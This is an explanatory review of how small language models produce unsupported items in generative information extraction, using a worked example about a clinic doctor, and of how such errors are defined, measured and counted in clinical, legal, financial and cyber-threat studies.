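# Unsupported items in extraction by small language models, and how to prevent them

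## What generative extraction is and what counts as absent from the source

Information extraction turns text into structured records, such as the people in a news story, the dates and parties of a contract, or the merchant and city behind a line on a card statement. For a long time, most systems did this by marking stretches of the text. *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys a newer approach, generative extraction, in which a language model reads the text and writes the record. This approach is flexible, but unlike marking, it can produce a record containing a name, date or figure that appears nowhere in the text.

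Suppose a program has to extract a person's name, employer, start date and birth year from the sentence "Dr Amara Okoye joined the Lagos clinic in March 2019." A correct record lists Dr Amara Okoye as the name, the Lagos clinic as the employer and March 2019 as the start date. It leaves the birth year empty because the sentence doesn't include one.

### Marking words and writing words

A marking system is usually an encoder, a network that reads the whole sentence and labels each piece of it. "Amara" gets a label for the beginning of a person's name, "Okoye" one for its continuation, and "joined" one for words that should not be extracted. An ordinary program then cuts out the words labelled for extraction. Every word returned therefore comes from the sentence, though the encoder can still miss the clinic or label Lagos as a person.

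A generative model has nothing equivalent to the label. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) points out that it can refer to its input only by producing another text, which is not guaranteed to match the input. Developers work around this by having the model copy the whole sentence with tags around the names, write out just the names for a program to look up, or give the character positions where each name starts and ends. Copies can differ from the source because models tend to correct typos, change capitals and sometimes correct factual errors. Positions can be wrong because models count badly. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports results for eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to find named entities in CoNLL2003, a standard set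 of news sentences. The models averaged an F1 score of 93.6 out of 100 when they copied the sentence with brackets around the names, and 61.6 when they gave character positions. F1 combines the share of the output that is right with the share of the right answers that the model found.

In the same study, Zhan and colleagues sorted the errors of one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B with bracketed output, and found no extracted entity that was absent from the sentence. A model that writes out its answer can therefore invent entities, but does not always do so. CoNLL2003 is an easy test of this, though, because the model has a sentence to copy, every correct answer is in it, and there is no field such as birth year to fill in when the sentence doesn't give one.

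Language models work in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Semin and colleagues give the example of "Hello.", which may go into a model as "Hello" and "." and come out as "Hel", "lo" and ".". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source text X and the tokens it has already written:

P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

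Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from these probabilities, either by taking the most likely token or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the output and repeats the step. After the model has written "2019-03" for Dr Okoye's start date, the next token could be a quotation mark, which ends the value, or a hyphen, which introduces a day. The source text influences both probabilities, but plain decoding never checks either token against it.

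### Why people fine-tune small models

A small language model has up to roughly 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This limit is a convention, and papers differ on it. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion, as well as definitions based on whether a model runs acceptably on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models inside a mobile app, puts the typical limit at 3 billion.

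Privacy is the most common reason for using small models. Clinical notes routinely contain protected health information, and *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) says that a hospital needs institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance before it can send them to an outside service. Walser and Fadel Argerich (2026), in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, rule out closed cloud services and compare only models of up to 8 billion parameters that an organisation can run on its own premises. The hardware can be modest. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports about 120 milliseconds per extraction for a 360-million-parameter model on an ordinary processor, but warns that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy by itself, since logs, disks and telemetry can still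 leak data.

Small models may also cost less to use. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost saving of 78 to 97 per cent on contract extraction compared with five large commercial models. In this test, a vendor evaluated its own product on 24 contracts. The product is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, so it may be larger in total than the label "small" suggests.

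Small models need the extra training because many of them extract poorly without it. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters, with two prompts each, on splitting Mastercard transaction strings into ten fields such as merchant name, city and website. The best untuned combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 75.8. Fine-tuning raised all sixteen scores, by between 20.8 and 92.1 points, with the largest gain taking a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 2.5 to 94.6. Huang and colleagues chose the version of each tuned model that scored best on the test records, which inflates the results slightly but explains little of gaps this large.

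The training in question is supervised fine-tuning. Someone assembles pairs of a source text c and the desired output y, here a transaction string and its correct record, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make each desired output more probable. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy,

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c),

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the desired output. Many projects use LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small added set. Nothing in the formula asks whether c supports y. The loss treats the desired output as right, whatever it contains.

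### Five answers to the Okoye form

An item is one extracted unit, such as an entity, a field value or a relation. An *unsupported item* is neither in the source text nor derivable from it by a step the task permits. An output is *faithful* when the source text supports all its items. The table applies these definitions to five things a model might write.

| Field | Output | Classification |
|---|---|---|
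| Start date | 2019-03 | Supported; permitted reformatting |
| Start date | 2019-03-01 | Unsupported; plausible completion |
| Birth year | 1978 | Unsupported; false fill |
| Employer | Lagos University Teaching Hospital | Unsupported; substitution |
| Name | the Lagos clinic | Supported text, wrong answer |

The string "2019-03" is not in the sentence, but it means the same as "March 2019". Extraction tools commonly allow this kind of reformatting. NuMind, a company that makes small extraction models, gives its NuExtract3 model an ISO 8601 date type that accepts a year and month alone, so the model need not supply a day. "2019-03-01" adds a day that the sentence doesn't give. The added day looks like formatting, but a payroll program that reads the record can't distinguish it from a real first of March. If the task instructions required the first of the month whenever the day is missing,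 the same string would be permitted.

A *false fill* is a value the model supplies for a field the source text has no information about. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for large commercial models, distinguishes this error from omission. It counts a hallucination when the human-made answer is an explicit null and the model supplies a value, and an omission when the answer has a value and the model leaves the field out. A false fill passes false information to the next system, while an omission loses true information.

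The form itself can force a false fill. If the birth year must be an integer and cannot be null, every valid record for Dr Okoye contains an invented year. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature that forces a model's answer into a given schema, requires every field to be present, and its guide advises developers to allow null for optional fields. The guide also warns that trying to fit the schema can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. This advice is for OpenAI's hosted models, but a required field that doesn't allow null constrains a small model in the same way. According to the model card for NuMind's *NuExtract-2-4B [experimental version]*, the model is meant to return null or an empty list when it identifies nothing relevant.

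Lagos University Teaching Hospital is a real institution, which makes the substitution harder to catch than nonsense would be. A reviewer who looks it up will find it in the right city, and can detect the error only by comparing the name with the source sentence.

The clinic in the name field is a different sort of mistake, because every word of it comes from the source. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this kind of error by giving models all the values and rules and asking them only to arrange 48 records in a nested structure. In one version of the task, Ministral 3 8B kept 95.8 per cent of the values but put only 66.5 per cent in the right place. The task had no prose to misread, so the figure doesn't estimate how often extractors make this error, but it shows that models can misplace values without misreading anything. In Zhan and colleagues' error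 analysis, which did involve reading, 38.2 per cent of LLaMA 3.1 8B's errors were correctly located entities given the wrong type. A program that searches the source for each output string would not catch any of these errors.

The sentence does not support "name: the Lagos clinic" as a claim about Dr Okoye. This error is still worth distinguishing from "1978" because the remedies differ. Forcing a model to copy from the source would prevent "1978" but would not keep the clinic out of the wrong field.

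### Faithful, true and correct

If the clinic's payroll shows that Dr Okoye actually started in April 2019, the sentence is wrong, and the output "2019-03" is faithful to it but untrue. If she was in fact born in 1978, the value the model filled in is true but still unfaithful, because the sentence gave no basis for it. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, give a medical example of an unsupported detail. A patient's record lists pneumonia and "antibiotics", and the generated text names amoxicillin, a common prescription for pneumonia that the record does not mention.

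An output is correct if it matches the answer the task requires. The clinic in the name field is incorrect, even though its words come from the source. An output can also be faithful but incorrect because it omits items. A record with all four fields blank contains no unsupported items, but it is useless. A count of unsupported items therefore means little without *coverage*, the share of source-supported items that the model extracted.

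Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define faithfulness as consistency with the provided source, and factuality as agreement with the world. They note that other researchers take the source as the "fact", which makes the two terms equivalent. A reported gain in "factual consistency" may therefore mean better agreement with the source or with the world.

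### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Ji and colleagues also divide hallucinations into two types, a division that much of the literature uses. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the division as central.

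For Dr Okoye, "2018-03" as the start date would be intrinsic. "1978" is extrinsic, like every false fill, because a source with no information about a field cannot contradict a value for it. "2019-03-01" is also extrinsic, since she may have started on the first of the month. The hospital is harder to classify because the sentence leaves unclear whether the Lagos clinic is a separate institution. If it is, the output contradicts the sentence, but a teaching hospital can have clinics.

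Even the line between supported and extrinsic depends on what outside knowledge a reader may use. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from summarisation, in which a document mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would see a paraphrase, while other readers would see an unsupported claim. The paper classifies a summary sentence as supported if the document alone implies it, and as contradicting if the document implies the opposite. If the document does neither, the sentence is Out-Dependent when the document and world knowledge together imply it, and fabricated when they do not. Across the models in the paper's benchmark of 2,044 sentences, an average of about 9 per cent of sentences were Out-Dependent, more than the roughly 6 per cent of GPT-5's sentences that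 were hallucinations. These are summaries, several of them by much larger models, so the figures indicate how common disputed sentences can be but do not give a rate for small extractors.

Whoever sets an extraction task can narrow that zone by replacing E with a short list R of permitted steps. The source then supports an item i when D and R together imply i. If a public register lists Dr Okoye's birth year as 1978, Ding and colleagues' scheme would move the value from fabricated to Out-Dependent. The value would still be a false fill on the form, because R does not include looking people up.

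If the example had a fifth field, country, whether its value was supported would depend on R. The blog post on NuMind's *NuExtract 2.0* describes deducing a country from a mention of its capital as something users legitimately want, and the company's models have two text types. A "verbatim-string" must appear in the input, while a plain "string" may be the result of reasoning. "Nigeria" is unsupported in a verbatim field. It is probably acceptable in a plain string field, although Portugal also has a town called Lagos and the sentence does not rule it out. Huang and colleagues' Mastercard task also permits values that are not literal substrings of the transaction text, because experts sometimes normalised the target values. A check that searched for each value in that text would count some correct answers as invented.

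## How unsupported items are counted, and how well the counts hold up

Any count of unsupported items depends on the rule used to decide whether the source supports an item, and the choice of rule can change the measured rate severalfold.

Suppose a small model returns four items for the sentence about Dr Okoye: her name, "Lagos clinic" as the employer, "2019-03" as the start date and "1978" as the birth year. Three rates describe this record.

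Unsupported-item rate: U = unsupported items ÷ all items in the output

False-fill rate: F = fields filled although the source has no information on them ÷ all fields on which the source has no information

Coverage: C = source-supported items that the model extracted ÷ all source-supported items

A search for the exact strings flags two of the four items, "2019-03" and "1978", which gives a U of 50 per cent. If the search first converts dates to a common format, it flags only "1978", and U is 25 per cent, the correct figure. F is 1 out of 1, since birth year is the only field for which the source has no information, and C is 3 out of 3. For an empty record, C is zero and U is 0 ÷ 0, which an evaluation script may print as a perfect score.

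U and F can differ widely. If a text answers 18 of a form's 20 fields and the model fills in all 20, U can be as low as 10 per cent while F is 100 per cent. Measuring F requires texts that lack some of the requested information. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025), a study of legal documents, built a separate test set for this purpose from passages that did not contain the requested entities.

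Measuring coverage requires a complete list of what the source supports, and experts don't always agree on what belongs on it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts listed the legal issues in the same 20 Italian court judgments. One found 47 and the other 37. The output of DeepSeek V3, a large model, covered about 60 per cent of the first list and 76 per cent of the second.

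### Matching strings

Exact matching accepts an item only if the same characters occur in the source. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts trivial changes as errors. *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models* (Volkanovska, 2025) tested four large models on scientific texts, using a strict comparison with human labels. The models sometimes deleted stray spaces, writing "WRF-UCM" where the text had "WRF - UCM", and the comparison counted each change as an error.

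Exact matching also misses some errors. It accepts misplaced text, such as the clinic in the name field, and it would accept "20" as Dr Okoye's age because those digits appear in "2019".

A normalising match converts the extracted item and the source text to a standard form before comparing them. Piccioli and colleagues use one to remove invented legal citations from their model's output. Their program first puts everything in lower case and strips out spaces and punctuation. If it finds no match, it uses a citation parser to convert the references into standard legal identifiers and compares those. If that also fails, it looks in the judgment for the citation's number, with the year within 100 characters of it. This last check would accept an invented citation with a real number and year but the wrong issuing authority, though the paper describes such cases as very rare.

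Piccioli and colleagues found that, judged by the experts' labels, the filter caught 29 of 31 invented citations and wrongly removed 7 of 233 valid ones. It flagged 14 per cent of all citations, and 12 per cent were invented, which is close enough for a count. The errors matter more when the filter deletes what it flags, since about one removal in five was a mistake.

Normalisation can hide details that the model made up. Some date parsers read "March 2019" as 1 March 2019, so a check that uses one of them would accept "2019-03-01" even though the model made up the day.

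Fuzzy matching accepts an item if enough of its words or characters occur in the source. This allows for small copying errors, but it gives every word the same weight. If a model writes "joined the Lagos clinic in March 2018", six of the seven words are in the sentence about Dr Okoye, an overlap of 86 per cent, and the only wrong word is the year. A longer extract can contain more errors and still pass. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracts factual statements from criminal-court opinions, reports that 91.75 per cent of the language model's extractions reached at least 95 per cent similarity, ignoring accents. At that threshold, a statement of 200 characters can have about ten wrong, enough to change a date or drop a "not". Fuzzy matching can also reject a correct item, because an abbreviation may share no words with the full name in the source.

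Embedding methods, which turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are, don't solve this problem. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, warn that two sentences on the same subject can score as highly similar even when they state different facts.

### Checking a quoted passage

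Some systems make the model quote the passage that supports each item, and a program then searches the document for the quotation. This lets a reviewer read a sentence instead of a whole paper. But the measured rate of unsupported items depends on how strictly the program matches the quotation and how well it reads the document.

In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the measured hallucination rate depended on the matching threshold and on whether text from tables and figures was included. A Gemini model extracted relations, with quoted evidence, from PDFs of scientific papers. Lowering the similarity required for a match from 80 to 70 per cent reduced the measured rate from 7.74 to 6.14 per cent. When text from tables and figures was excluded, the rate was 1.44 per cent at the higher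 threshold and 0.63 per cent at the lower one. Much of the original rate may therefore reflect the difficulty of matching text from tables and figures rather than invented quotations.

A quotation can also be genuine but irrelevant. A model could copy the whole sentence about Dr Okoye as its evidence for "1978", and a program that only checked that the quotation was in the document would accept it. *FIRME* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026), which describes a system that builds a long-term record of investors' interests, traces each item through four stages: the document, the quoted evidence, the entity as the text words it, and the standardised name that goes into the database. An extracted relationship counts as a hallucination if the quotation is not in the document or the entity is not in the quotation. The second check requires a word overlap of 0.7, with a language model as a fallback for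 paraphrases. A separate rate covers errors in standardising the name.

Under this scheme "1978" fails because it is not in the quoted sentence. But "Lagos University Teaching Hospital" passes as grounded if the model first copies "the Lagos clinic" and then standardises it to the hospital's name. The mistake then appears only as a normalisation error, so FIRME's hallucination rate is narrower than U. The table gives both rates for FIRME's extractor and for GraphRAG, another extraction framework, though none of the models is small.

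| Documents | Extractor and model | Hallucination rate | Normalisation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor calls | FIRME, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Investor calls | FIRME, GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 7.74% |
| Earnings calls | FIRME, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Earnings calls | FIRME, GPT-5.4-mini | 5.87% | 22.16% |
| Earnings calls | GraphRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.5% | 17.0% |

On earnings calls, GPT-5.4-mini had a slightly lower hallucination rate than Opus 4.6, but more than a fifth of its standardised names were wrong. The two rates can't be added together, because one relationship may fail both checks. Neither check tests whether the quotation supports the claimed relation or whether the relation runs in the right direction, so a clinic entered in the name field would still pass.

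### Entailment models and trained detectors

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a record with one, a program has to turn each item into a sentence, such as "Dr Okoye was born in 1978", and the result depends partly on the phrasing. This check goes beyond word matching, because "The person's name is the Lagos clinic" should fail even though all its important words are in the source. An entailment model may also reject a derivation that the task allows, such as a country deduced from its capital, because it does not have the list of permitted steps.

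Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *FaithLens* that entailment-based methods struggle with varied and fine-grained errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter detector, also called FaithLens, that labels a claim as faithful or hallucinated and explains why. They compared it with other detectors on 12 datasets using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims so that both groups count equally. FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100, GPT-5.2 86.1, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck 80.7, and the much smaller AlignScore 75.6.

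The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. AlignScore ranged from 45.7 on one set of news summaries to 92.2 on another dataset, and FaithLens from 79.0 to 92.4. The datasets cover summarisation, answers based on retrieved documents, dialogue and multi-step reasoning, but not filling in records. The results therefore don't show how FaithLens would handle a bare date or a merchant name.

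The labels behind such scores are imperfect too. According to an earlier study that Si and colleagues cite, 9.1 per cent of the examples in the original benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6 per cent had the wrong label. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version.

Even a good detector can badly distort a low rate. If p is the true share of unsupported items, s the share of those that the detector flags and q the share of supported items that it correctly passes, then

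measured rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Take a hypothetical extractor with a true rate of 2 per cent, and a detector that is right about 90 per cent of the items in each group. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6 per cent. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, and fewer than one in six points to an unsupported item. An evaluator who knows s and q can solve for the true rate:

p = (measured rate + q − 1) ÷ (s + q − 1).

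That requires a hand-labelled sample from the same task, since s and q can vary between tasks as much as the scores above did. Treating a low token probability as a warning sign takes less work, but it failed in *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations*, where some correct extractions had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities.

### Language-model judges

The most flexible automatic check is to give a large language model the source and the item and ask whether the source supports the item. The instructions can include the task's rules, such as permission to reformat dates. Malin and colleagues found that language-model evaluators most often correlated best with human judgement, although their review covers summarisation, question answering and translation rather than extraction.

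Acharya and colleagues offer direct evidence on extraction. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged whether the quoted evidence supported 1,000 extracted relations. Gemini agreed with the individual annotators on 95 to 96 per cent of them, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. When most relations are fine, though, two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

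κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa was 0.640 to 0.700 between Gemini and the annotators, and 0.616 to 0.689 between annotators. These figures can be used to work out agreement on the rejected relations, which matter most here. The two annotators who agreed least gave the same verdict on 94.6 per cent of all relations, but on only about half of those that at least one of them rejected. Gemini and the majority vote of the three annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the relations that either rejected. Gemini did as well as a single annotator in this test, but single annotators are not very reliable on the rare bad relations. Gemini also saw only the quoted evidence, so the test doesn't show whether it can detect quotations whose original context changes their meaning.

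A judge may accept a plausible addition because it has learned the fact elsewhere, or reject a correct technical term that it does not recognise. *DTScribe* (2026), which presents a pipeline for extracting system descriptions with locally run models, warns that a judge may favour polished writing and have a limited grasp of specialist terms. Adding a judge to that pipeline improved average extraction accuracy by about 2 per cent but increased processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. A judge from the same model family as the extractor may also be prone to the same errors. Zhang, Gao and Shiao reduced that risk by using a Google model to judge extractors built on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

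### Human annotation

Human reviewers can apply the task's rules, read the whole document and notice when an item is right but badly worded. They are slow, so the samples are usually small, and the counts depend on the categories they use.

In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) manually audited the output of their system TRACE-KG, running on GPT-5. They took 64 relations from 25 articles, half from cases where the extracted graph supported a known fact from the article and half from cases where it did not. Each relation has two entities and a link between them, so each half had 96 elements. The auditors compared every element with the passage the system cited for it.

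| Category | Meaning | Successful cases | Failed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grounded | The passage supports it accurately | 88 | 77 |
| Over-generalised | Correct, but broader than the passage | 6 | 9 |
| Distorted | In the passage, but with altered meaning | 2 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | No basis in the passage | 0 | 4 |

Abolhasani and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not the main way their system fails. This is right under their definition of hallucination, but the count depends heavily on that definition. Hallucinated elements make up 4.2 per cent of the elements in the failed cases. Adding distorted elements, many of which would count as unsupported under a stricter reading, raises the figure to 10.4 per cent, and adding over-generalised ones raises it to 19.8 per cent. They found no hallucinated elements in the successful cases, but a true rate of about 3 per cent could produce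 that result by chance even if the 96 elements were independent, and three elements from one relation are hardly independent.

The two halves also should not be pooled into an overall rate, because failed cases made up half the audit but only about 9 per cent of all the fact checks on these articles.

### Why precision and F1 hide the problem

Most extraction papers compare the output with a human-made reference record and report precision (the share of the output that matches the record), coverage (which they call recall) and F1. Precision counts every mismatch alike, whether or not the source supports the item, so it is not simply the opposite of U.

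Two records for Dr Okoye both leave the birth year empty. The first gives her name and start date correctly but names Lagos University Teaching Hospital as the employer, which is an unsupported item. The second gives the employer and start date correctly but puts "the Lagos clinic" in the name field, which is a misplaced item, not an unsupported one. Both records have a precision of two-thirds and the same F1.

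*From archive to resource* (2026), which extracts data from old study reports, uses a language-model judge with a separate label for values extracted where the reference had none. The scoring loses this distinction because it counts these false fills and wrong values together as false positives. Partial matches count as correct, so a date with an invented day could raise the score. The judge's labels contain most of what is needed to calculate F, but precision and F1 alone don't.

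The reference record can also be incomplete, so that correct items count as errors and lower an extractor's precision. Volkanovska found that the human labels in one dataset marked "GCM" (general circulation model) as a climate model in some places but not in others. Models also found organisms that the labels lacked, such as "guinea pig" and "termites". In an earlier study that Volkanovska describes, human annotators accepted many predictions that the reference counted as errors.

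Volkanovska proposes sorting mismatches into four classes: known entities with the wrong label, possible entities missing from the reference, known entities with an invented label, and pure noise, where neither the entity nor the label is valid. This is more informative than F1, but it doesn't isolate unsupported items either. A string that occurs nowhere in the text would count as a possible entity if its label was valid, and only a comparison with the source can distinguish it from an entity that is in the text but missing from the reference.

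Scoring only whether items are supported by the source can favor a model that leaves out many facts. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked six large models to explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races from structured timing data. The task is not extraction from text, so the scores don't show how small extractors perform, but the same measurement problem applies to them. A program had derived every relevant fact from the data, so Santillana could calculate both the share of claims that were supported and the share of facts each explanation covered. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, at 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the facts and ranked last on F1 score, which combines the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with 0.82 of its claims supported, because it covered 0.84 of the facts.

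An extractor can lower its unsupported-item rate in the same way, by leaving more fields empty, and a cautious prompt may encourage this. Asking for completeness does not reliably prevent it. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact that the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

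## How often it happens in real documents

Published rates of unsupported items in extraction from real documents range from about 1 to about 30 per cent. The highest comes from a 7-billion-parameter model reading psychiatric notes, and the lowest from much larger models reading reports on cyber-attacks. The tasks and definitions differ too, so the range doesn't predict the rate for any particular extractor.

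Few audits count how often fine-tuned models below 10 billion parameters extract items that are absent from the source document, although many organisations would deploy such models. Counts exist for Argentine court rulings and for receipts, but they come from experiments comparing training methods rather than from audits of systems in use.

### Clinical notes

*Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest count of unsupported items for a small model. The study used 200 interview notes from the emergency department of a South Korean hospital, 50 for each of four diagnoses. The model was openbuddy-mistral-7b-v13.1, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral tuned for conversation in Korean and other languages, but not for extraction. It translated each note into English, then listed the five most important diagnostic clues,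 once from the Korean original and once from its own translation.

The researchers compared every clue with the note by hand. They could not verify 301 of the 997 clues from the Korean notes (30.2 per cent) or 134 of the 1,003 from the English translations (13.4 per cent). Some of these mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis or treatment when the note described only persistent symptoms. Others were typical of the illness but absent from the note, such as disturbed sleep in a patient with depression. A few came from mistranslation, as when the model translated a patient's mother as a grandmother, who then appeared among the clues.

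The same model processed the same 200 cases in both languages, so the difference in rates can't be due to model size or the choice of patients. Translating the input into English cut the rate by more than half, even though translation errors counted against the English version. A rate measured on English documents may therefore greatly understate the same model's rate in another language.

The task probably raised both rates. Kim and colleagues asked for five clues from every note, and the model supplied almost exactly five, whether or not the note contained five good ones. The clues were also meant to support a diagnosis, which encourages more inference than asking for a date or a drug name. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, so the study does not measure how often they would have agreed independently.

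*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, slightly above the size limit used here. The model had to find listed clinical features in notes that medical students wrote during a licensing exam. On 1,839 test notes, it produced 3,081 "hallucinated" features with only a few examples in its prompt, and 311 after fine-tuning that included a penalty for confident wrong answers. Missed features also fell, from 6,376 to 708, so the tuned model did not reduce hallucinations by extracting less.

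The test notes contained 20,360 reference features. If each feature the model found corresponds to one of these, the hallucinated share of its output fell from roughly 18 per cent to 1.6 per cent. These figures may include supported items, because a program counted as hallucinated every feature that did not closely match the experts' labels, even if it was in the note and the experts had not marked it.

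### Documents that lack the expected information

A fine-tuned model can do well on the kind of document it was trained on and still invent items when given another kind. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated review of 117 publications, reports that language models fine-tuned on randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, invented trial details when given other types of study.

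The review presents this as a general finding but cites only one paper for it, *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues, 2023). Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, which has about 780 million parameters, on 1,964 abstracts of randomised trials. For each result in an abstract, the model had to write the treatment, the comparison treatment, the outcome, the direction of the effect and a supporting passage.

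Wadhwa and colleagues then ran the model on Trialstreamer, a database that collects trial reports automatically, and extracted about 1.2 million results from 657,698 studies. They report that some of these studies were misclassified as randomised trials, and that the model hallucinated treatments, outcomes and findings for them. They do not count the misclassified studies or the hallucinated results, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

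The paper's main test could not have revealed this problem, because Wadhwa and colleagues left out documents with no annotated results. All 89 test abstracts therefore had something to extract. Three doctors judged whether each generated combination of treatment, comparison and outcome appeared in the abstract. The reported precision was 0.85, which suggests that up to 15 per cent of the combinations were unsupported, even for genuine trials. Some of these may have been misreadings rather than inventions. For example, in a separate error analysis, the model sometimes swapped the treatment and the comparison.

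Schmidt and colleagues' review helps explain why there is so little evidence on this point. Of the publications it covers, 96 per cent describe systems built for randomised trials, and only six describe fine-tuning a large language model. The review also cites a study in which untuned models made up participant numbers, so this kind of error can occur without fine-tuning.

Research on summarisation, a related task, gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning can cause unsupported items. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after training it on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. Of the 240 test inputs, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from American companies' annual reports. The original model invented amounts of money in 5.4 per cent of cases and the tuned one in 82.5 per cent. Further training on financial questions and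 arithmetic raised the rate to 90.8 per cent.

The difference was largest when the input contained no absolute figures. The original model invented an amount in 0.8 per cent of these cases, and the two tuned models did so in 90 to 100 per cent. The tuned models often inserted the same amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into unrelated summaries. This resembles a false fill, but a summary has no field to leave empty, and an extractor trained on many empty fields might behave quite differently. Li and Liu's percentages therefore do not establish rates for extraction.

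### Real text from the wrong context

In long documents, most wrong items may be text that appears in the document but answers a different question. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested this with three models on 315 reports describing 354 hacking campaigns. The models had to list the groups behind each campaign, the software vulnerabilities involved and the techniques used. Two were low-cost commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the third was the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. All three were prompted, not fine-tuned, and none is small by this report's definition.

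The models found most of the right answers, but most of the items they listed were wrong. Coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, and precision from 0.03 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 vulnerability identifiers per report, although the reference never had more than two.

To find out what the extra items were, Qian sampled 360 of the extracted items and had two other language models classify them, with a third settling disagreements. After weighting, 65.6 per cent were background mentions, names that were in the report but did not belong to the attack in question. Another 19.9 per cent were relevant but missing from the reference. Only 1.2 per cent had no support in the text.

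Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but the categories add up to 100 per cent only if they include the 12.7 per cent of items that matched the reference. The 1.2 per cent is therefore closer to an unsupported-item rate, and the share among errors alone would be about 1.4 per cent. No human checked the classifications, and both figures are lower bounds because the program that searched for mentions was deliberately lenient.

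The audit by Abolhasani and colleagues also suggested that invented items are rare, but their system's design discourages invention, since it extracts from one short passage at a time and checks the results against fixed rules. Both studies used large models, so neither shows that small models rarely invent items.

A background mention is still an error for whoever uses the record. If a report says that a group used one vulnerability this year and another three years ago, a record that lists the older one under the new attack is false. The strictest reading of "unsupported" applies to the whole claim, not only the name. Under that reading, many of Qian's background mentions would count, and the rate would be far above 1.2 per cent.

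### Evidence and confidence in the cyber-threat reports

Qian also measured an evidence hit rate, the share of extractions whose claimed evidence appeared in the relevant segment of the report. When a match required 95 per cent similarity, the rate was 23.5 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash, 37.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39.6 per cent for GPT-6.1-Sol. On this measure alone, most of the output would look ungrounded.

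Much of the shortfall reflects differences in wording. A model might give the standard name "Spearphishing Link" when the report describes a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment. The way the program handled line breaks in the PDFs also mattered. In a trial on 30 reports, the hit rate was 4.6 per cent when the program treated every line break as the end of a sentence, and 22.0 per cent when it joined the broken lines. A low hit rate can still be a practical problem, because a reviewer can't quickly check an item whose evidence is hard to find.

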